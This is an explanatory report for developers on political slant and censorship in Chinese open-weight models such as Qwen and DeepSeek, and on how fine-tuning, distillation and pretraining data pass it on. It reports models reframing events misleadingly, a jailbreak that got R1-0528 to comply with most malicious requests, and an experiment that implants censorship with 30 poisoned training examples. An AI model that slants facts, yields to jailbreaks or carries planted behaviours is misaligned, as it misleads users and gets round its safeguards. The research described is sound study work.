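Developers usually build customized models on Qwen, so changes between its generations matter more to most of them than R1's behaviour. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of Qwen vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They also tested three models from other Chinese makers and two non-Chinese models, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. All nine have open weights and are small enough for a developer with a modest budget to fine-tune.

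The test centers on 200 images covering ten sensitive topics, such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The researchers mostly asked the models for a neutral description, in Chinese and in English, and collected 21,708 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each response separately for refusal, missing or false facts, and framing that advances the Chinese government's account. GPT-5.5 then scored all the responses again.

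| Qwen model | Refusal | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Newer Qwen models answer more often than older ones but slant more of their answers, so tracking only refusals would make Qwen appear to have become more open. The slant usually comes from substitution. One response described a column of tanks in central Beijing as a "military parade", and another described a detention camp as a vocational training centre. Searching for refusal phrases, a common and inexpensive way to test for censorship, caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers.

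The trend may have other causes. The four models differ in size, and the last one has a different architecture. The typical answer also grew from 203 characters to 806, which leaves more room for a slanted phrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and design but treat the added length as part of the change. Whatever the cause, a developer who builds on the last model inherits its longer, more slanted answers.

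The comparison between countries is less certain. Claude rated 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers as slanted and 4.0% of the two non-Chinese models' answers, a ratio of about 3.2. GPT-5.5's scores and those of three human experts both give a ratio of about 1.6. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference isn't statistically significant at the model level after correction for multiple comparisons. As one would expect, the gap in percentage points was larger on sensitive images (18.4% versus 5.9%) than on politically related but officially acceptable ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao (3.5% versus 0.4%).

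Prompt language made a clearer difference. Every model gave slanted answers more often in Chinese than in English (16.0% versus 5.9% overall). The proportional increase was similar in Chinese and non-Chinese models.

Omission, by contrast, didn't distinguish the Chinese models from the non-Chinese ones. About 85% of all responses lacked expected facts or had errors, and the non-Chinese models did slightly worse. Most of these failures reflected limited ability rather than censorship, because a small model asked to describe a photograph often doesn't recognize the event. Counting every missing fact as censorship would have made Pixtral and Llama appear more censored than Qwen.

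These rates probably understate the problem for ordinary chatbots. When the researchers named the subject in text instead of showing a picture, slanted answers rose to 36.5% and refusals to 25.0% across the nine models. The AI judges also missed more than half of the slanted answers that the human experts identified. But the experts agreed with each other only moderately on framing, much less than on refusal, so none of the exact rates is very reliable.

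### The US government's tests

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, has measured framing differently, by counting how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did.

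A ratio like this can be large even when the absolute rates are low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The trade site iHLS reports that there were 190 questions.

Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that builds an English or Spanish product on Kimi might therefore notice little of this agreement unless a customer writes in Chinese.

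CAISI has an interest in the outcome. A White House plan directs it to assess a rival country's models, and its announcement of the DeepSeek results opens with the Commerce Secretary's claim that "American AI dominates". Still, its finding that Chinese prompts bring out more official framing agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, who have no such role.

On its page about Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI names R1-0528, an older model, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Just Security went beyond these results when it published the claim that CAISI had found alignment with the party deepening in every new Chinese model.

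### Most of the results concern older models

The best-documented Chinese model, R1, dates from January 2025, and developers starting a project now can build on much newer models. There is less evidence on models from 2026. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with its optional reasoning mode switched off, and Ko tested Kimi K2.5 with ten questions.

CAISI's later publications don't fill the gap. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards but doesn't test political narratives, and its assessment of Kimi K3 covers cyber capability. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. His letter relies on press reports for the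 claim that CAISI had stopped.

Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, has tested Kimi K3 for honesty and refusals, among other things. It warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting company's behaviour as well as the model's. Ko's results may have the same problem because they all came through OpenRouter.

A developer considering V4 or Kimi K3 can't fill these gaps by extrapolating from R1's political behaviour. V3 and R1 came from the same company within weeks of each other but behaved very differently on the R1dacted prompts, and Qwen's rates changed severalfold between generations.

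### Values that have nothing to do with China

An assistant built for a church, a school or a patients' association may rarely be asked about Tiananmen Square. How it talks about faith, marriage, abortion or children's duties to their parents matters much more. None of the studies above surveyed Chinese and Western models on these subjects, so their results are not evidence that Chinese models are more conservative, more collectivist or less concerned with individual rights.

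Ko cites a study by Peng and colleagues (2026) of the general political leanings of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most leaned left or centre-left, and neither a model's size nor whether its weights were open predicted much about its leaning. Ko's summary gives no separate figure for the Chinese models, but a pattern this widespread suggests that models from different countries share some political leanings. A conservative organization might then want to change the politics of a Western base model as much as those of a Chinese one.

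In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave a DeepSeek model more than 400 international crisis scenarios. Its choices resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. This is a reason for caution about using it in security work, but it isn't evidence of specifically Chinese values.

Chinese and American models do differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests about hacking. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but still far more often than the American ones. Part of the difference in the GLM-5.2 tests may lie outside the models, because CAISI ran the Chinese weights on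 its own servers but left the American companies' external safeguards switched on.

Qiu and colleagues tested R1 on 20 control topics unrelated to China, including LGBTQ issues worldwide, internet censorship in Iran and the George Floyd case, and found no blocked or off-topic answers. Pan and Xu found smaller gaps on less sensitive material, as did Yang and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that the censorship is fairly specific to subjects the Chinese state cares about. But 20 topics is a small sample, and a keyword test can't show whether R1's comments on LGBTQ issues were sympathetic or hostile.

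Developers cannot always separate political values from cultural ones. Tibetan Buddhism and the treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang involve religion and individual rights as well as Chinese politics. An assistant for a Muslim community could answer questions about prayer and family law well but describe the detention of Uyghurs as vocational training. To find such problems, its developer would have to test the base model on questions the community's members ask, in every language they use, and read the full answers instead of counting refusals.

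## Do those values come from the pretraining data or from later training?

If a chat model's maker introduced an unwanted slant in post-training, a developer may be able to avoid it by starting from the pretrained checkpoint, provided the maker has published it, and redoing the post-training with different examples and rewards. A slant that comes from the pretraining text will already be in the checkpoint.

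The best evidence suggests that one kind of value, the tendency to side with particular countries, comes from post-training. Other experiments show that pretraining text can also change a model's politics, and that ordinary post-training doesn't always undo the change.

### Seven checkpoints and their chat models

Bladon and Bent compared the checkpoint with the chat model in seven families: Mistral (France), Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma (United States), and Alibaba's Qwen, Baichuan, Zhipu's GLM and 01.AI's Yi (China). The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so each can run on a single consumer graphics card.

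They ran the forced-choice scenarios described earlier with all 28 pairs from a list of eight countries. They counted a scenario only if reversing the question also reversed the preference in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and prompt language. A model's China score is its average over those scenarios and over the countries paired with China, and a positive score means the model favours China.

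In English, the Qwen 2.5 checkpoint scored −0.15 and the chat model +2.91. The scores are natural logarithms of odds, so they convert as follows:

$$e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86 \qquad e^{2.91} \approx 18 \qquad e^{2.91-(-0.15)} = e^{3.06} \approx 21$$

The checkpoint's odds of siding with China were about 0.86 to 1, which is not significantly different from neutral (p = 0.15). The chat model's odds were about 18 to 1, an increase of about 21-fold. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 18-fold, but 18 is the chat model's odds.

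The other families changed less, and not all in the expected direction:

| Model | Maker's country | Checkpoint | Chat model | Chat model after writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −3.27 |
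| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −4.65 |

The checkpoint scores of the three Western models can be calculated from the shifts and final scores that Bladon and Bent report. All three models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Mistral's chat model ended at odds of about 16 to 1 against China, almost as lopsided as Qwen's odds in China's favor, so a Western chat model isn't a neutral starting point either.

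Three of the four Chinese families moved towards China, while Yi moved slightly away from it. Only Qwen ended clearly pro-China. Baichuan's and Yi's final scores are not reliably different from zero, and GLM's is just below zero. GLM's checkpoint is the anomaly described earlier, which may already have been trained on instruction data. Bladon and Bent exclude it from their claim that checkpoints are nearly neutral, but they still count GLM among the families that moved in their maker's direction.

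That count is six out of seven. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125), so the count alone is weak evidence. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. Without GLM, the same test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.07. The evidence for a large change in Qwen is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general rule that post-training favours the maker's country.

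### How well the Qwen result holds up

Bladon and Bent began only the chat models' prompts with a sentence acknowledging both sides, which might have caused the difference. Removing that sentence changed the Qwen and Mistral scores by at most 0.3. Both models' preferences also kept the same direction under three other wordings of the question.

They also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen's chat model was most favourable to "Zhaodong" (+0.88), which sounds Chinese, and least favourable to "Bretherland" (−1.03), which sounds English. The model can't have memorized anything about how either country behaves, so at least part of its preference depends on the sound of the name.

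Qwen favoured China as strongly in procedural disputes, such as those over trade or maritime boundaries, as in charged ones over sovereignty or nuclear weapons. A developer who checks only questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen could therefore miss the preference. It was strongest against Japan and the United States (+4.39 and +4.34) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78).

A simple instruction doesn't remove the lean toward China either. When a system message told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of almost 4 to 1 for China.

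The last column of the table gives a better reason for caution. It shows the results when each chat model wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing. Qwen's preference shrank to odds of about 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices showed almost no preference, because it tended to pick option B whichever country that was. GLM, which was nearly neutral in the original test, ended at about 12 to 1 against China. The headline figure for Qwen therefore describes its first token in a multiple-choice test, and an assistant that writes full answers may be much less slanted.

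A checkpoint's low score can mean that it has no preference, or that the question doesn't bring one out. Mistral's checkpoint gave the two answer letters together only 0.04% of the probability, so its score is weak evidence of what the model would write. Qwen's gave them more than 99%, which makes it a better test case, but Bladon and Bent accept that even such a checkpoint may have preferences their method can't elicit. In that case, post-training may reveal an existing preference instead of creating one.

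They also can't show whether supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or safety training caused the shifts, or whether any laboratory intended them. Training a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests could change how it judges countries as a side effect.

### What DeepSeek's models suggest about censorship

Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so their study doesn't test political censorship. They also dropped an early DeepSeek model because its answers didn't reverse when they reversed the question.

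DeepSeek's later models partly fill this gap. V3 and R1 share a pretrained checkpoint, V3-Base, yet V3 censored far fewer of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues used. Their choice of prompts exaggerates the difference, but the rest must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining or from how each model was run. R1 also gave full answers once the researchers had started its reasoning for it, so the information was in its weights, and later training had apparently taught it when not to use it.

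This makes V3-Base look like a promising place to start. But the comparison doesn't show how V3-Base itself would answer, because both tested models had been post-trained.

### State media in the pretraining text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of political slant in pretraining text. They collected about 730,000 Chinese articles, mostly newspaper articles that followed a government script, with the rest from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying official doctrine. They then searched for similar wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public pretraining dataset made from web pages.

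To compare two documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 0 if the documents share no such sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The team treated 0.2 or more as a match. By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, contained wording from the collected articles, about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia contributes. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who filters out official domains would still keep most of them.

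Western models were probably trained on this material too. When given the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, commercial GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them word for word.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the team gave Llama 2 13B further pretraining, followed by standard post-training in English. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents had smaller effects. When asked whether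 China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

The slant survived post-training, which suggests that a developer's own round may not remove whatever slant the checkpoint contains. But the post-training was in English and wasn't meant to change the model's view of China. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would affect Qwen. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but didn't test any model made in China.

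The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. The team found signs of the same pattern in commercial models. In 75.3% of cases, human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable to the government when the prompt was in Chinese rather than English. The Claude Sonnet result that Fortune reported also comes from this study. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free.

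State media in the pretraining data may affect models most in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer who builds an assistant for Uyghur speakers can't avoid that text by choosing a Western base model, because model makers everywhere train on much the same web data.

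Bladon and Bent's data contain a hint of this influence. All seven of their checkpoints, including the Western ones, scored higher for China in Chinese than in English. The differences were mostly small, from 0.06 to 0.81, but they existed before post-training.

### Political leanings under a neutral surface

For domestic politics, the link between pretraining text and opinions appears stronger. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three model families whose makers publish their training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

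Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios ranging from 1.7 to 1 to 6.3 to 1. About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned one way or the other, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. The dataset that OLMo's maker used for supervised fine-tuning was the most lopsided. A developer who replaces a model maker's post-training with a public dataset may therefore exchange one political slant for another.

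The researchers then measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the training data, each issue's score was

$$S_{\text{pol}} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions. The two sets of scores were closely related (r = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most of the checkpoints, and it persisted through post-training.

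A correlation can't show that the documents caused the opinions, and language models supplied the labels. All three families are mainly English-language, and none is Chinese. The post-training data also contained little political content, so a deliberate attempt to change a model's opinions might still succeed even though the correlation persisted.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what happens inside a model during such training. Llama 3.1 8B represents a piece of text at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress had identified a direction among these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text in the chat model. Tam measured how far along this direction each of 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", fell in the checkpoint and in the chat model.

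The checkpoint's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, while the chat model's stayed between −0.01 and 0.39. The text differed in the same way. The checkpoint predicted disaster when continuing the sentence about Medicare for All, but it described access to abortion as a right. The chat model described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

Tam then altered the numbers inside each model while it was writing. When she added a component associated with attacks on Joe Biden, the checkpoint called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model kept describing them neutrally. In earlier work, though, pushing the chat model along the full partisan direction had reversed its positions. She attributes these results to post-training disconnecting partisan material from the output without deleting it.

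The study covers one model and American party politics. Since the classifier came from the chat model, Tam warns that the checkpoint's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic. This weakens the comparison of the scores but not of the text. The checkpoint writes in whatever voice the opening words suggest. Opposite voices can cancel out in an average, so a checkpoint can look neutral on Bladon and Bent's test and still produce one-sided text.

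Her results also show how much test format matters. Llama 3.1's chat model gave balanced responses when it could finish a sentence freely, while Llama 3's picked answers that sided against China when it had to choose from lettered options.

### How much the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Bladon and Bent's main results concern invented disputes between countries, described in English. Waight and colleagues looked at praise and criticism of the Chinese government, mostly in Chinese. Ceron and colleagues compared positions on domestic policy, and Tam studied how one model represents American partisanship.

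Waight and colleagues changed only the pretraining text and got different political answers, so Bladon and Bent's conclusion that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than pretraining can't be right as a general rule. The evidence does support the narrower claim that most of the preference for China measured in Qwen 2.5's chat model, in English, appeared after pretraining. That result is the most relevant to developers who build on Qwen, but the model dates from 2024, and none of these studies repeated the test on Qwen3.5 or on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

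Giving checkpoints from different makers the same post-training would be a stronger test, because any remaining difference between them would have to come from pretraining. Bladon and Bent instead suggest testing saved copies of a single model from each stage of training. OLMo's maker publishes such copies, but Chinese laboratories generally do not.

Until someone does this, the checkpoint is the better starting point for a developer who wants to avoid a maker's political choices. It helps least with Chinese-language assistants, where state media has the most influence. The developer also gives up the maker's training in following instructions, using tools and refusing dangerous requests, and has to replace all of it.

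### Why Chinese companies do political post-training

Chinese law gives companies a strong reason to control what their models generate. The main regulation is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English. It took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics, including when they select training data.

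Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before opening to the public. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this registration in 2024. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

Article 2 of the Measures covers services offered to the public in China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description, in which every Chinese model needs government approval before release. Publishing weights for foreign developers may therefore not trigger the rules by itself. But many of the laboratories that publish weights also run chatbots in China, and if they use the same model for both, the weights that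 foreign developers download include the post-training done for the Chinese service.

The Chinese national standard *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation, took effect on 1 November 2025. It has separate chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, and more than half of it is an appendix on how to carry out the security assessment. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly, in the introduction to its English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

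An earlier standard, which CSET also translated, names more than 30 risks and includes guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history. A company that follows such guidance needs a model that gives acceptable answers instead of refusing everything. Pan and Xu quote an account by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which government auditors checked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. Post-training is the obvious way to meet such a requirement because it can change specific answers without a new pretraining run. The requirement may also help explain why newer Qwen models refuse less often but slant more of their answers, though no study has shown this.

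The rules also cover pretraining. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) has one chapter on collecting, processing and using pretraining data and another on fine-tuning data. According to Pan and Xu, the Cyberspace Administration reported after a 2025 enforcement campaign that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If a company filters an event out of its pretraining data, its checkpoint will lack the facts about it, and a developer will have to add them as well as change how the model answers. R1's answers suggest that DeepSeek's filtering, at least, left in a good deal of such information.

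Some evidence suggests that the rules changed how models behave. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's tests released before the Measures took effect, and it refused political questions in Chinese far less often than the later ones. But ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive at most. Regulation also can't fully explain Bladon and Bent's results, since Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI all operated under the same rules, yet only Alibaba's chat model clearly sided with China.

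### Western answers in Chinese training data

Values can also reach Chinese models from American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says such outputs reached V3-Base through ordinary web pages and not by design. In either case, V3-Base may have learned some of its habits from an American company's post-training.

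Any such influence would be hard to find in the results above. It might make a Chinese model's politics more like those of American models. Yi's slight movement away from China is consistent with that, but also with many other explanations. Whatever V3 learned from OpenAI's answers, it still gave stock official replies to some of the prompts that R1 censored.

The training data of a base checkpoint that learned from recent web pages probably includes many chatbot answers, with the refusals and cautious phrasing that the chatbots' makers trained into them. A developer who chooses this checkpoint over the chat model avoids its maker's own post-training but still gets traces of other companies' post-training from that data. It makes little difference to the developer whether the laboratory copied these answers on purpose or found them on the web.

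## What survives when a model is fine-tuned, distilled or deliberately retrained?

DeepSeek's six distilled models censor almost none of the prompts that R1 censors, so a derivative doesn't automatically inherit the politics of the model it learned from. What it inherits depends on which model's weights it starts from and what its developer trains it on. The evidence is weakest for the most common method, fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary task.

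### Fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary task

Suppose a company fine-tunes a Qwen chat model to draft contracts. The obvious experiment is to ask the model about Taiwan or Xinjiang before and after the training and compare the full answers. No such experiment on a Qwen derivative appears to have been published by October 2026, although Qwen is the most common base model.

Fine-tuning on contracts might leave the maker's political training intact, because contract data contains no political questions and so nothing that contradicts that training. But fine-tuning often damages behaviours that it doesn't target. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on virtually any dataset weakened a model's safety training, which researchers mostly explain as forgetting. If political refusals are equally fragile, some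 Qwen derivatives may refuse less than Qwen does and move back towards the behaviour of the checkpoint. Forgetting would probably have less effect on a slant that the model learned from its pretraining text. Both predictions are guesses, because no one has yet run the experiment.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) is the closest test on a Qwen model. Terry trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA, each on about 100 short answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One version learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry then asked both versions and the original to rate nine American political subjects from 0 to 9.

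The original model gave more than 95% of its probability to a single digit on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned versions spread their answers much more widely. They often answered 0 on support for the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original answered 5, and occasionally answered 1 on gay marriage, where the original answered 9.

The coastal and Southern versions moved in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction, although Terry had expected the coastal one to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Some of the change was confusion. When Terry asked the Southern version to explain its rating of 1 for gay marriage, one of its replies was that the rating should have been 9. The training may also have taught the model to state opinions, which the original usually denies having. None of the questions concerned China, so the study can't show whether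 an official line on Taiwan would have survived. But it does show that 100 trivial examples can disturb a Qwen chat model's answers on subjects the examples never mention.

### Opinions that shift by accident

Experiments on models other than Qwen have found similar side effects. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned small Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma models on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. They then gave each model the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that produces a social score and an economic score. The scores shifted significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral data, and in 24 of 32 after training on political data.

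Kamal and colleagues take the result mainly as a reason to doubt the questionnaire, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Rewording the prompt also changed many of the scores. A developer who gives a model this test before and after fine-tuning will probably see a difference, but can't tell from the scores whether the model would answer a user's question differently.

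Graham and colleagues found a more orderly effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They wrote 200 questions about economics and prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each, all in dry academic prose and defensible on the facts. They also made smaller datasets that resemble ordinary commercial material. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the political lean of answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The shift is the average score after training minus the average before it, and a positive number means a move to the left:

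| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that treats individual complaints as structural problems | 50 | +0.15 |

The workplace advice shifted the model almost as far as the openly left-leaning economics did. Even the balanced economics answers moved it slightly to the right. Some individual answers were much more extreme than the averages. On eight open questions such as "What do you think about [group]?", the original model gave no extreme answers, but the version trained on right-leaning economics did 28% of the time. Its score on school mathematics problems barely changed, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

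The effect doesn't depend entirely on the judge model, because a multiple-choice version of the test gave a similar pattern. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, where the two economics datasets produced shifts of −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data only partly reduced the effect. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning one still differed significantly from the original on two of ten subjects.

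The two studies seem to disagree about whether the content of the training data matters. It probably does, at least for GPT-4.1. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as noise. But fine-tuning can also change questionnaire scores for reasons unrelated to politics. Kamal and colleagues mostly counted whether a score had moved, so random changes could count too.

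A model built on Qwen may therefore keep some of Alibaba's unwanted opinions and acquire others from the developer's own dataset. A model built on a Western base could also acquire unwanted opinions from that dataset.

### Fine-tuning the pretrained checkpoint

A developer who starts from the checkpoint never loads the weights that the maker's post-training changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters for Qwen. The method compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. For Qwen2.5, it trains the checkpoint on harmless material until its activations match those of the chat model, then looks for other kinds of prompts on which the two still differ.

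The Qwen checkpoint and its chat model differed more on sensitive Chinese politics than on any other group of prompts. In the same procedure with a Llama 2 checkpoint and its chat model, the two differed less on this group than on the average harmless group. A Qwen checkpoint can apparently learn much of the chat model's ordinary behaviour without learning its special treatment of Chinese politics. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen 2.5's preference for China in disputes between countries appeared after pretraining.

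But the study measured activations rather than answers, so a large difference could reflect a refusal, a slanted answer or merely a more cautious one. The paper also calls the behaviour "deliberately installed", which activations can't establish.

Waight and colleagues' experiment showed that starting from the checkpoint doesn't remove a slant in the pretraining text. The developer also needs thousands of example answers to turn the checkpoint into an assistant. Many developers generate these with an existing chat model, as Graham and colleagues did when they imitated a typical commercial project. If that model is Qwen or DeepSeek, the developer is still training on its answers, even without using its weights.

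### What distillation passes on

Naseh and colleagues gave DeepSeek's six distilled models the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Each model censored 15 to 30 of them, or 0.15% to 0.30%. The rates differed little by base model, at 0.26% to 0.30% for the four Qwen-based models and 0.15% and 0.25% for the two Llama-based ones. In most of the censored cases, the model wrote some reasoning before refusing or giving a stock answer, usually about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The team thinks DeepSeek's training samples may have included a few censored answers.

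DeepSeek's six distilled models are evidence that very little of R1's open censorship passed to them. Naseh and colleagues conclude that censorship can pass "imperfectly" through distillation, but they base this on a separate experiment in which they deliberately added censored answers to the training data.

The low rates also do not show that the distilled models are politically neutral. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock answers, so they would have missed a fluent answer that adopted official vocabulary. The prompts were a poor test of anything the models inherited from Qwen, because the researchers had selected them based on R1's behaviour. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of them.

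*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the activations of a later distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its method describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to recognizable ideas, and reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models uses. The paper found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the distilled model and, in a separate comparison, a similar one in Qwen3-8B. Strengthening or weakening such a feature made the model more or less inclined, respectively, to censor and to take the government's side on sensitive Chinese topics.

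The comparison can't show whether the distilled model acquired this feature from Qwen's weights or from DeepSeek's text, or how often the feature affects ordinary answers. The same method found an American-exceptionalism feature in Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening it made the model produce claims that the United States is superior. A developer who avoids Chinese weights by distilling into Llama may therefore replace a Chinese slant with an American one.

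### Thirty examples are enough

In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They then tested the fine-tuned model on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers in the training data, about 3% of the total, the model gave censored answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With only ten, it did so for 82%.

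The added answers were stock paragraphs. Replacing ten of them with one fixed refusal sentence raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%, possibly because a repeated sentence is easier to memorize. A developer who searches a training set for apologies would find those ten refusals but miss the stock paragraphs, which worked almost as well.

Training on censored answers had little effect on the model's reasoning ability. The model solved 84.6% of a set of mathematics problems after training on no censored answers and 81.2% after training on 30. Its score on a set of difficult science questions rose slightly, from 41.9% to 43.4%. But the model began to censor more questions on ten other sensitive Chinese topics, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

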